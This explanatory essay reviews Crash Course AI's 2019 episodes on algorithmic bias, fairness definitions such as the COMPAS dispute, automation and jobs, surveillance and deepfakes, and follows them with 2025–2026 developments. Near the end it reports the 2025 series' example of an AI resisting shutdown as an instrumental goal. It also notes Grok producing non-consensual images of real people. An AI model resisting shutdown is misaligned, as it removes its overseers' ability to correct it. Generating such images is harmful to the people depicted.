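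He also expects the people who use a system like HireMe! to make sure that its recommendations are fair. But in his own story, the manager follows the 24 percent prediction. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people to estimate defendants' risk with the help of an algorithm. Participants did worse than the algorithm alone, couldn't judge its accuracy well, and responded to its advice in ways that raised their estimates more for Black defendants. They were paid online workers, not judges, but the result is a reason to doubt that a human check is enough.

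Ashe reports that some people want to test algorithms like medicines. He may have had in mind a *Wired* article by Mark Nitzberg and Olaf Groth. According to CHAI's *Mark Nitzberg Publishes WIRED Article Advocating for an FDA for Algorithms* (2019), a notice from Nitzberg's research centre, the two wanted "digital-clinical trials" of the algorithms that select people's news. Harvard Business Review's *We Should Test AI the Way the FDA Tests Medicines* (2021) later proposed randomised trials for predictive algorithms, partly because predictions can be self-fulfilling. For HireMe!, a trial could mean hiring some applicants at random, regardless of score, and seeing how they perform. Few employers would welcome this method, but it would provide the missing evidence about the Johns.

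Ashe says there was "nothing like that in the works yet", which was too strong. The FDA, the American medicines regulator, had authorised an AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease in 2018 after a clinical trial. In April 2019, members of Congress had proposed a bill requiring assessments of high-risk algorithms, though it didn't pass. New York City began enforcing a narrower rule in 2023, requiring employers to publish yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. The audits cover sex and race but not age, so they wouldn't detect HireMe!'s preference for the young. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found published audits from only 18.

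### The right to an explanation

A month before the bias episode, Crash Course's *Humans and AI Working Together* (2019) described another safeguard, which was to explain an algorithm's decisions to the people affected. Ashe gives the example of a loan officer who must tell a customer which factors led an algorithm to recommend refusal. He says many European countries "are now making it a legal right" to receive such explanations. In fact, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was a single law that had applied in every member state since May 2018, and lawyers disagreed about whether it contained that right.

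In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining why it made a specific decision. They read the GDPR's requirement that companies give "meaningful information about the logic involved" as covering only the general explanation. The law mentions an explanation of a decision already reached only in a recital, an introductory passage that isn't binding. An earlier draft had put it in the binding text, and they inferred that legislators removed it on purpose.

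In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, Selbst and Powles (2017) replied that the duty to give meaningful information is a right to explanation, whatever it is called. They argued that information is meaningful only if it helps people exercise their other rights, such as the right to contest an automated decision.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, largely took this second view in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit score. The scoring company told her little more than that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and the information it supplied suggested that her credit was good. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court found "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. The company must explain which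 personal data it used and how, and a complex formula alone isn't enough. It could meet this duty by showing how far different data would have changed the outcome. A company that pleads trade secrecy must show the material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

So Ashe's claim was premature in 2019 but has since become more accurate. The right still covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so it may not apply when a loan officer makes a real decision. It also helps individuals more than groups. A rejected applicant might learn that a higher income would have changed the result, but not that the lender turns down women twice as often as men.

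### Other lists of bias

Ashe's "at least 5 types" of bias are one of several ways to divide the subject. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996) used three categories, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarises as preexisting bias from society, technical bias from the limits of a design, and emergent bias that appears when people use a system. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Barocas and Selbst went through the steps an employer takes to build a model and asked how each could break American discrimination law. Suresh and Guttag named five sources of harm, three of which closely match types on Ashe's list.

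| Crash Course | Friedman and Nissenbaum | Barocas and Selbst | Suresh and Guttag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data reflect society | Preexisting | Biased labels, proxies | Historical |
| Too few examples | No close match | Data collection | Representation |
| Data miss the real quality | Technical | Choice of target and features | Measurement |
| Feedback loops | Emergent | Part of data collection | Part of measurement |
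| Deliberate manipulation | No close match | Masking | No close match |

"Masking," in which an employer hides deliberate discrimination behind a model, only partly matches the Tay example, because the Twitter users who corrupted Tay were outsiders. Ashe gives no example of a company using an algorithm to discriminate on purpose.

Suresh and Guttag's other two sources are aggregation bias, where one model serves groups that need different models, and evaluation bias, where the test data don't represent the people a system will serve. They illustrate aggregation bias with diabetes, whose complications and blood-sugar measurements differ between ethnic groups. Ashe names neither, but the pet lab has an evaluation problem and probably an aggregation problem too.

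They are also clearer about data that describe the world accurately, such as the fact that women ran 5 percent of the 500 largest American companies in 2018. They think the data can't settle whether an image search for "CEO" should show 5 percent women, and that this is a question for the people it affects.

### What "fair" might mean

Episode 18 has "fairness" in its title but never defines it. Ashe tells viewers to judge for themselves whether PredPol is fair, and tells users of HireMe! to make sure its recommendations are fair. By then, largely because of one program, researchers had spent three years arguing over what that would involve.

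COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high score meant the same thing for both groups, since about the same share of high-scoring Black and white defendants went on to reoffend.

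Both sides had their figures right but were using different fairness criteria. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, sets out four:

| Criterion | What must be equal across groups |
|---|---|
| Calibration | The chance of reoffending at each score |
| Predictive parity | The chance of reoffending among people rated high risk |
| Error rate balance | The false positive rate and the false negative rate |
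| Statistical parity | The share of people rated high risk |

ProPublica had tested for error rate balance, and Northpointe for predictive parity. Statistical parity, which suits hiring better than criminal justice, would require HireMe! to recommend the same share of older applicants as of younger ones. Other criteria concern individuals. One requires a system to treat similar people similarly. Another, counterfactual fairness, rules out any causal path from a protected characteristic to the decision.

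Chouldechova used some simple algebra to explain why COMPAS could not satisfy both sides. Take a group of n people and define four quantities:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the program rates low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it rates high risk.

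The group contains p × n reoffenders, so the program correctly rates p × n × (1 − FNR) people as high risk. It wrongly rates (1 − p) × n × FPR people as high risk. By the definition of PPV, the wrong ratings divided by the correct ones must equal (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV. Therefore:

(1 − p) × FPR ÷ (p × (1 − FNR)) = (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV

The n cancels, and rearranging gives:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

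If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose that PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.35 in both groups, that each has 600 people, and that half of group A but only 30 percent of group B reoffend:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 300 | 180 |
| Reoffenders rated high risk | 195 | 117 |
| Non-reoffenders | 300 | 420 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 130 | 78 |
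| False positive rate | 43% | 19% |

A high-risk rating is right 60 percent of the time in both groups, as Northpointe would want. But a person who would never reoffend is more than twice as likely to get one in group A as in group B, which was ProPublica's objection. If the developers reduced group A's false positive rate to 19 percent without missing more reoffenders, a high-risk rating would be right 78 percent of the time in A and still 60 percent in B. A program can generally meet both standards only if the two groups reoffend at the same rate or it makes no false positives. In the Broward County data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended.

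In 2016, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores. Except in special cases, a calibrated score can't have the same average in the two groups both among reoffenders and among non-reoffenders.

Algebra alone can't establish which criterion matters most. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one" and shows that the choice depends on how the scores are used. If a high rating adds 12 months to a sentence, non-reoffenders in group A will serve about three months more on average than those in group B. If a high rating instead brings help with housing or addiction, non-reoffenders in group A will get more of that help. The base rates are also open to question because they are measured by arrests, which may partly reflect policing.

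A ten-minute lesson has little time for such impossibility results. Columbia Journalism School's *Algorithmic Accountability and AI Fairness*, a recorded class for journalists, centers on them and is meant to cover more than 20 definitions of fairness, but its students had already spent a week on accountability reporting.

### The structural critique

Some researchers thought the mathematical debate was too narrow. Andrew Selbst and four colleagues argued in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019) that a fair algorithm can still be part of an unfair system. A developer who checks only a risk score overlooks that a judge may follow the score for some defendants and ignore it for others. They also warned against assuming that the best solution must be technical.

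Kate Crawford, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, had distinguished two kinds of harm in a 2017 lecture. A harm of allocation withholds something, such as a job or a loan, from a group. A harm of representation demeans or stereotypes a group, even if nobody loses an opportunity. Most fairness criteria apply only to allocation, because they need decisions with countable errors. Ashe covers both kinds, using HireMe! and image searches for nurses as examples, but doesn't distinguish between them.

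AI Now published its annual report on 12 December 2019, the day before episode 18. It urged researchers to move beyond technical fixes for bias and consider the wider politics of AI. It asked governments and businesses to halt face recognition in sensitive settings until they had studied the risks and had adequate rules. It also wanted regulators to ban the use of supposed emotion-reading programs in important decisions such as hiring. The company HireVue was then analysing applicants' facial expressions in video interviews, and announced in January 2021 that it had stopped.

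On this view, the questions to ask about HireMe! are why Robots Weekly should score applicants at all and what the applicants can do about it. Ashe comes close to such questions in episode 14, when he asks how people can "claim more power" over harmful uses of their data. He doesn't return to the point in the bias episode, where he mostly proposes ways to improve the system, on the assumption that it will stay in use.

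Rejecting a system also has drawbacks, because the alternative is usually a human decision. The Columbia class cites research suggesting that statistical predictions could let judges jail fewer people without increasing crime, and also reduce racial disparities. A critic who wants to abolish a risk score needs to compare it with the decisions judges would make without it. The structural critique is strongest where the prediction has little scientific basis, as with reading character from faces.

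### Was the omission justified?

There is a good case for the episode's approach. Its audience started at middle school, and understanding the COMPAS dispute requires conditional probability, which many of those viewers hadn't learned. People also need to accept that a system can be biased before they can care which definition of fairness it violates. The lab shows that a well-meaning developer can remove the sensitive labels, get a perfect test score and still build a biased model, which the formulas don't teach. The structural critics' argument would be hard to turn into code that a 14-year-old could run.

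This is a good reason to leave out the algebra, but not the disagreement over what fairness means. Ashe could have said in two sentences that people use several definitions of fairness and that a system often can't satisfy them all. Without that, viewers may think careful monitoring will eventually produce a fair algorithm, and that only careless developers fail to build one.

### The disputes in 2025 and 2026

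The impossibility results still hold in 2026, and teachers still use the papers. A 2024 course reader from Data Responsibly includes both *Machine Bias* and Chouldechova's article. Much of the newer research concerns chatbots and image generators, which often don't make the kind of yes/no decisions that the old criteria apply to. Gupta and Brown (2026), for instance, measured representation by counting male programmers in generated pictures. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), Angelina Wang and colleagues argued that language models should sometimes treat groups differently, for example when a law does. They found that common methods of reducing bias can make models worse at recognising those cases.

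Derek Mobley, a job applicant over 40, sued the software company Workday, claiming that its screening tools discriminated against older people. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, without deciding whether the tools were biased. A month earlier, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to give low priority to disparate impact cases. Under the disparate impact doctrine, a practice can be illegal because of its effects even if nobody intended to discriminate. Most of the cases in episode 18 involve discriminatory effects that nobody intended.

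Amsterdam tried to apply the fairness research by building a fair model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, as MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* reported in June 2025. The first version wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often than others. Developers reweighted the training data, which reduced the gap, but in a live pilot the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead. The city abandoned the project, which a council of welfare recipients had opposed in any form.

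## Jobs, surveillance and deepfakes, from the 2019 episodes to the 2025 mini-series

In episode 14, four weeks before the bias episode, Ashe addressed a worry he kept seeing in the news, that AI would take everybody's jobs. He says people and AI do best as teams. A program can search through many possibilities and never gets tired or hungry, while people are better at insight, language and social signals. In one example, a program picks out the most probable diagnoses and a doctor chooses among them. In another, a virtual assistant answers customers' easy questions.

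### Do teams of people and AI win?

Ashe's main evidence is centaur chess, in which a person and a chess program play together as one side. He says the first tournament took place in 2007, but open tournaments began in 2005, and Garry Kasparov played a match of this kind in 1998. Ashe also says that in 2014 centaur teams won 53 games while programs playing alone won 42. This score is weak evidence because he leaves out the draws, which are common at this level, and because two equally strong sides would produce a gap this large by chance in about 3 of every 10 sets of 95 decisive games.

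Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds very little. The rules of international correspondence chess allow players to consult programs, and nearly every game between its top players now ends in a draw.

Experiments outside chess have had mixed results. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination usually beat people alone, but on average it did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It tended to do worse than the better one on tasks that involved making decisions, and to do better than it on tasks that involved creating something. The combination also did better where people alone outperformed the AI alone.

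Ashe's medical example is a decision task. In 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors a set of difficult cases and let half of them use the language model GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, but GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The doctors seem to have gained little from the model, perhaps because they didn't know when to trust it. Customer support fits Ashe's account better. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 support agents and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15 percent, with the largest gains among the least experienced.

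All of Ashe's examples depend on both partners having something to contribute. Once a program does the whole task better than a person, an employer has little reason to pay for the team.

### Jobs lost and jobs created

Ashe says that AI and automation "has and will take people's jobs", and he doesn't want to play down what that does to people's lives. He compares this to the spreadsheet, which put many bookkeepers out of work but created new accounting jobs. In 2015, NPR's *Planet Money* reported that the United States had lost about 400,000 jobs for bookkeeping and accounting clerks since 1980 and gained about 600,000 for accountants. Those totals don't show what happened to the clerks, many of whom would have needed a degree to take one of the new jobs.

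Economists were already arguing about how many jobs AI threatened. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 percent of American employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They used supervised learning, which Ashe teaches in the series. Together with machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They trained a model on features such as how much creativity and social skill each job requires, then used it to score 702 occupations. The labels were experts' opinions, which the model could only extend to other jobs. It gave accountants a 94 percent chance of automation, although accounting is Ashe's example of a job that technology created.

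Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected in 2016 that people with the same job title do different things. Using a survey of what individual workers did at work, they found that only 9 percent of jobs in 21 rich countries consisted mostly of tasks that machines could take over. Both figures are estimates of what technology could do rather than forecasts of unemployment, which also depends on costs, wages and new kinds of work.

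Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo dealt with new work directly in 2019. In their account, automation displaces people from some tasks, but it also raises output, and new tasks can bring people back in. The total paid in wages is:

wages = workers' share of output × output

Suppose an economy produces 100 and workers receive 60 percent of it, so wages total 60. If automation raises output to 110 but cuts the workers' share to 50 percent, wages fall to 55. If new tasks then raise the share to 56 percent, wages rise to 61.6. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that between 1947 and 1987 new tasks increased American demand for labour about as fast as automation reduced it. In the three decades before the series, from 1987 to 2017, they estimated that automation reduced demand by about 0.7 percent a year and new tasks offset only half of that loss, so the spreadsheet was an optimistic example.

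Ashe is gloomier in the final episode, Crash Course's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He says that driving trucks, tractors and delivery vans was among the most common American jobs in 2014, and asks whether self-driving vehicles will put all those people out of work. He also cites the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, who pointed out that American factories were producing more with fewer workers. Automation only partly explains this. Competition from Chinese imports also eliminated many factory jobs after 2000, and the economist Susan Houseman showed in 2018 that most of the growth in manufacturing output came from one industry, computers and electronics.

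The drivers have mostly kept their jobs so far. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 2 million heavy truck drivers in 2019 and 2.2 million in 2024. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, but only within mapped areas, which makes them level 4 on the five-level scale of automation that Ashe describes. A level 5 car could drive anywhere.

Office work, which Ashe's final episode hardly covers, changed sooner. In a paper whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Such a relative gap can arise because exposed jobs shrink, other jobs grow, or both. In *Generative AI* (October 2026), the Banque de France likewise found that permanent hiring of young people in France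 had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no clear drop in total headcount. By contrast, a Statistics Canada study, which Head Topics reported in November 2026, found that youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

If AI is causing the gap, Ashe's division of labour may help to explain it. He gives machines the rote work and leaves people the work that needs judgement, but beginners often do the rote work and learn judgement by doing it. A firm can follow his advice and keep all its experienced staff, but still stop hiring graduates.

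### Coupons, cameras and cookie dough

In the last episode Ashe also returns to surveillance, starting with what he calls a "now-famous story" about the American retailer Target. The company worked out from a high-school student's purchases that she was pregnant and sent her maternity coupons, which her family saw before she had told anyone.

The story comes from a 2012 article by Charles Duhigg in *The New York Times Magazine*. A Target statistician, Andrew Pole, had found about 25 products that together indicated whether a shopper was pregnant. Duhigg described a father near Minneapolis who complained to a store manager about the coupons his daughter had received and later apologised. Duhigg got the account from an employee who took part in the conversation, and he named neither the father nor the daughter. Pole's model was real, but nobody has shown that it picked the daughter. In a 2020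 essay, the data scientist Colin Fraser argued that she could have received the coupons for other reasons.

Even if the story were true, it would be weak evidence of the model's accuracy. If 200 of 10,000 shoppers are pregnant, a model that flags 80 percent of them and 5 percent of the others will be right about 160 shoppers and wrong about 490, so about three-quarters of the coupons will go to people who aren't pregnant. Most of those people would throw the coupons away, and only the correct guesses would make the news. Tim Harford made a similar point in the *Financial Times* in 2014. Ashe asks whether we want companies to use our data this way, which matters even when the guess is wrong, but he treats the program as more reliable than the evidence allows.

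His next examples are face recognition on cameras at intersections and location data from phones. He says the data can improve traffic models and bus routes, but they also mean that someone is always watching. Eight days before the episode came out, *The New York Times* had published an investigation of a leaked file with 50 billion location records from the phones of more than 12 million Americans. The reporters could follow individuals from home to work, although the file contained no names.

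Ashe then imagines that people who leave home late at night are more likely to commit crimes. You go out only for cookie dough, but an AI detects that you have left, and he asks whether it should call the police to watch you "just in case". Crimes are so rare that even if going out late made one several times as likely, nearly everyone the police watched would be innocent. The scenario resembles predictive policing, except that the AI singles out a person instead of a neighbourhood.

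Ashe says there are "very few laws or protections" on AI, which was broadly true, although in May 2019 San Francisco had banned its police and other city departments from using face recognition. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited police from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions such as finding missing people, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in serious crimes. It also prohibits using a profile alone to predict that a person will commit a crime, which would cover the cookie-dough case. The United States has no comparable federal law, and the rules vary by state and city.

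### Recommendations

Recommender systems also constantly collect data about people, but many users welcome the results. In episode 15, *How YouTube Knows What You Should Watch*, Ashe explains how YouTube might decide whether to suggest an art channel to John-Green-bot. The program makes a table with a row for each user and a column for each channel. A 1 means the user subscribed, a 0 means the user watched without subscribing, and a blank means the user has never seen the channel. To fill in a blank, the program finds users with similar rows and gives their choices extra weight.

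Suppose that 700 of 1,000 similar users subscribed to the art channel, but only 800 of 4,000 others. If each similar user counts five times, the prediction is:

(5 × 700 + 800) ÷ (5 × 1,000 + 4,000) = 4,300 ÷ 9,000 ≈ 48 percent

Without the extra weight it would be 30 percent. Ashe calls this collaborative filtering and says it also uses a video's content and popularity. Researchers usually call that combination a hybrid system, and use "collaborative filtering" only for predictions from other users' behaviour.

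The same arithmetic can stereotype people by treating membership of a group as a preference. A program might assume that John-Green-bot wants to watch *WALL-E* and *RoboCop* because he is a robot, but Ashe objects that being a robot doesn't mean he likes robot films. In the lab episode a week later, Crash Course's *Let's Make a Movie Recommendation System* (2019), Ashe looks for a film that suits both his taste for action and the robot's for romance.

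He also warns that recommendations can trap people in "ideological echo chambers", where they mostly see opinions they already share. Later experiments support only part of this. In 2023 Brendan Nyhan and colleagues published a study of 23,377 Facebook users during the 2020 American election. About half of what a typical user saw came from like-minded sources. The researchers cut that exposure by about a third for some users over three months and found no measurable effect on how polarised their political attitudes were. Three months may be too short to undo years of habit, but the result counts against a strong, immediate effect.

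Ashe advises using a private browser window and staying logged out when you don't want a recommender to learn from what you do. He rightly adds that this doesn't mean total privacy. In 2024 Google agreed to destroy billions of records to settle a lawsuit over the data it had collected from people browsing privately.

### Deepfakes

A deepfake is video, image or audio made or altered with AI to show something that didn't happen. Crash Course dealt with deepfakes in 2019 by linking, in the YouTube description of episode 18, to *Above the Noise*, a series for teenagers from the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED. According to KQED's *Deepfakes* (2019), the video came out on 10 June, two months before Crash Course AI began, and lasts about six minutes. The host, Myles Bess, explains the damage deepfakes can do and asks Ashe how to spot them.

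The text that accompanies KQED's *Deepfakes* advises viewers to look closely at eye movements and facial expressions, search Google for another version of the video, check its upload date with YouTube DataViewer, and slow down before sharing.

The first of these has aged badly. Some early deepfakes rarely blinked, but their makers soon corrected that. In 2024, Alexander Diel and colleagues combined 56 papers on how well people detect deepfakes and found that people were right about 56 percent of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing. In NOVA's *How AI Deepfakes Are Really Made*, the forensics expert Hany Farid has trouble telling his own recorded voice from a fake.

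Searching for another version can still work for the deepfakes that KQED had in mind, in which someone alters an existing video, because the original may be online. Farid's definition also includes scenes that a program invents entirely, which have no original to find. For these, a search may still turn up a fact-check or show that no trustworthy outlet has the picture. Science Friday discussed one such case in 2026, when fake images of Nicolás Maduro in custody spread after American forces captured the Venezuelan president. The capture was real, so a viewer who checked only whether it had happened would have accepted the pictures.

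Experts still recommend pausing before sharing, probably because this doesn't depend on how convincing the fake is. In an interview with the Canadian finance company Neo Financial, Craig Silverman, a journalist who specialises in online misinformation, similarly recommends waiting, checking sources you trust, and running a reverse image search.

None of this does much for the people whom deepfakes hurt most often. KQED pointed out that women were the most common victims, usually because someone had put their faces into pornographic videos to humiliate them. The company Deeptrace confirmed this in September 2019, when it counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classified 96 percent as non-consensual pornography. Such a video humiliates its victim even when viewers know it is fake. In early 2026 Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, was producing images of real people in bikinis without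 their consent. The remedy is to remove such material, and KQED did urge viewers to demand more from social media companies. The American Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

### "AI doesn't work that well yet"

In the final episode, Ashe named three themes of the course: AI is in more places than ever, it is awesome, and it "doesn't work that well yet". He said he still couldn't ask his phone to do much, and that researchers didn't know how to build even specialised AI for most problems.

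That was a fair description of the products he was using but is now out of date. Ashe explains Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge questions a hidden person and a hidden machine to work out which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran it in 2025 with five-minute text conversations. When they instructed GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, judges took it for the human 73 percent of the time. By late 2026 AI agents could send email and make purchases for their users, and they often finished programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

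Ashe expected researchers to approach general intelligence in "baby steps", by joining specialised systems together. Much of the progress came instead from training single models on enormous amounts of text. OpenAI had released the full version of one such model, GPT-2, seven weeks before the episode.

The questions he leaves with viewers have lasted better. When a company or government introduces a new technology, he wants them to ask where the data came from, whether AI should be helping people in this situation at all, and whether it is the right tool. They should also ask what privacy they are giving up, whether anyone is auditing the model, and whether it does what its developers hoped. These questions apply as much to a system that works well as to one that fails. But viewers will often be unable to answer them because companies don't publish the information. On the Foundation Model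 Transparency Index, which scores AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose, developers averaged 58 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025, although its researchers had revised the criteria in between.

### *Futures of AI*

Crash Course returned to the subject in November 2025 with a short series called *Futures of AI*, hosted by Kousha Navidar. In its preview, Crash Course explained that AI was changing too fast for a full course of 12 or more episodes. It promised never to tell viewers what to think, and to offer a "zoomed-out foundation" for their own opinions. TheTVDB, a database of television and web series, lists the five episodes:

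| Episode | Release (2025) | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1, The History of AI Explained | 19 November | How AI developed and how to measure its progress |
| 2, How is AI impacting society? | 26 November | Growth, wealth and power, deepfakes |
| 3, How close is the worst case scenario? | 3 December | AI that improves AI, superintelligence |
| 4, The Alignment Problem Explained | 10 December | Misuse, misalignment, precaution |
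| 5, How Should AI Be Governed? | 17 December | Company policies, laws and treaties |

The 2019 series was mostly about how AI works, while the 2025 mini-series is mostly about its consequences. The description of Crash Course's *The History of AI Explained* (2025) includes only one technical subject, which is how to measure progress with benchmarks and predict it with scaling laws. Benchmarks are standard tests for comparing models, and scaling laws are formulas that predict how much a model will improve with more data and computing power.

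Episode 2 first appeared as Crash Course's *How could AI transform society?*. Its description presents two futures, one with booming economies and plenty of free time and another that is "a lot darker". A chapter of just over a minute covers how AI could concentrate wealth and power. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's equation, any share of output that workers lose goes to the owners of machines and other capital, which suggests one way this could happen. The episode spends two and a half minutes on deepfakes, which had only a link in 2019.

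The largest change concerns extreme risks. In episode 1 of the 2019 series, Ashe put killer robots in the distant future. In episode 14, he mentioned an AI that aims to minimise suffering and does so by ending all life, but he called this a science-fiction trope. The description of Crash Course's *The Alignment Problem Explained* (2025) opens with almost the same idea, but here the answer to whether a robot with a good cause could destroy the world is "maybe".

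The alignment problem is the difficulty of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. Part of the difficulty comes from instrumental goals, which are steps that help with almost any task. A robot can't fetch coffee once it's switched off, so one that plans well might resist being switched off, even though nobody gave it that goal. The episode's chapters on misalignment and instrumental goals last almost six minutes, compared with less than two for deliberate misuse by people. Its last chapter makes the case for the precautionary principle, the idea that society should act against a grave danger before it has proof. That comes close to recommending a policy, despite the promise in the preview.

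Much of Crash Course's *How close is the worst case scenario?* (2025) is about AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that proposes changes to computer programs, tests them and builds on the best ones. In 2025 Google reported that one of these changes had cut the training time of Gemini, the model behind AlphaEvolve, by 1 percent. AI had thus sped up AI development slightly, and it has since taken on a growing share of the leading laboratories' research.

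The word "bias" doesn't appear in the preview's list of topics or in the chapter titles of the first four episodes. Navidar may still discuss bias, for example in the part about how AI could transform society, but the topic no longer has its own episode.

The videos' descriptions link to a shared list of sources, ask for donations and thank individual patrons, but name no sponsor. Control AI, a campaign group that wants limits on the most powerful AI systems, sponsored a separate video about AI on Complexly's science channel, SciShow. The video *SciShow Is Lying to You about AI. Here are the receipts* accused that episode of using hypothetical extinction to distract from existing problems such as disinformation. This objection would be harder to make against *Futures of AI*, whose listed topics also include misinformation, surveillance and the effects on workers.

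Crash Course also told viewers that it had not used AI to create the series and that every Complexly video was "human-made". In August 2026, Randolph reported in *Hank Green AI controversy raises questions for science communicators* that Green, the company's co-founder, had admitted relying heavily on ChatGPT to research video scripts. Randolph doesn't connect this to *Futures of AI*.

The final episode of Crash Course's 2025 mini-series, *How Should AI Be Governed?*, covers a subject that Ashe had barely touched. In 2019 he told viewers that the most important thing they could do was to be "educated and involved". In 2025 the advice still included having a say, but the episode's description also lists ways people were trying to govern AI, from the policies of AI laboratories to international treaties.
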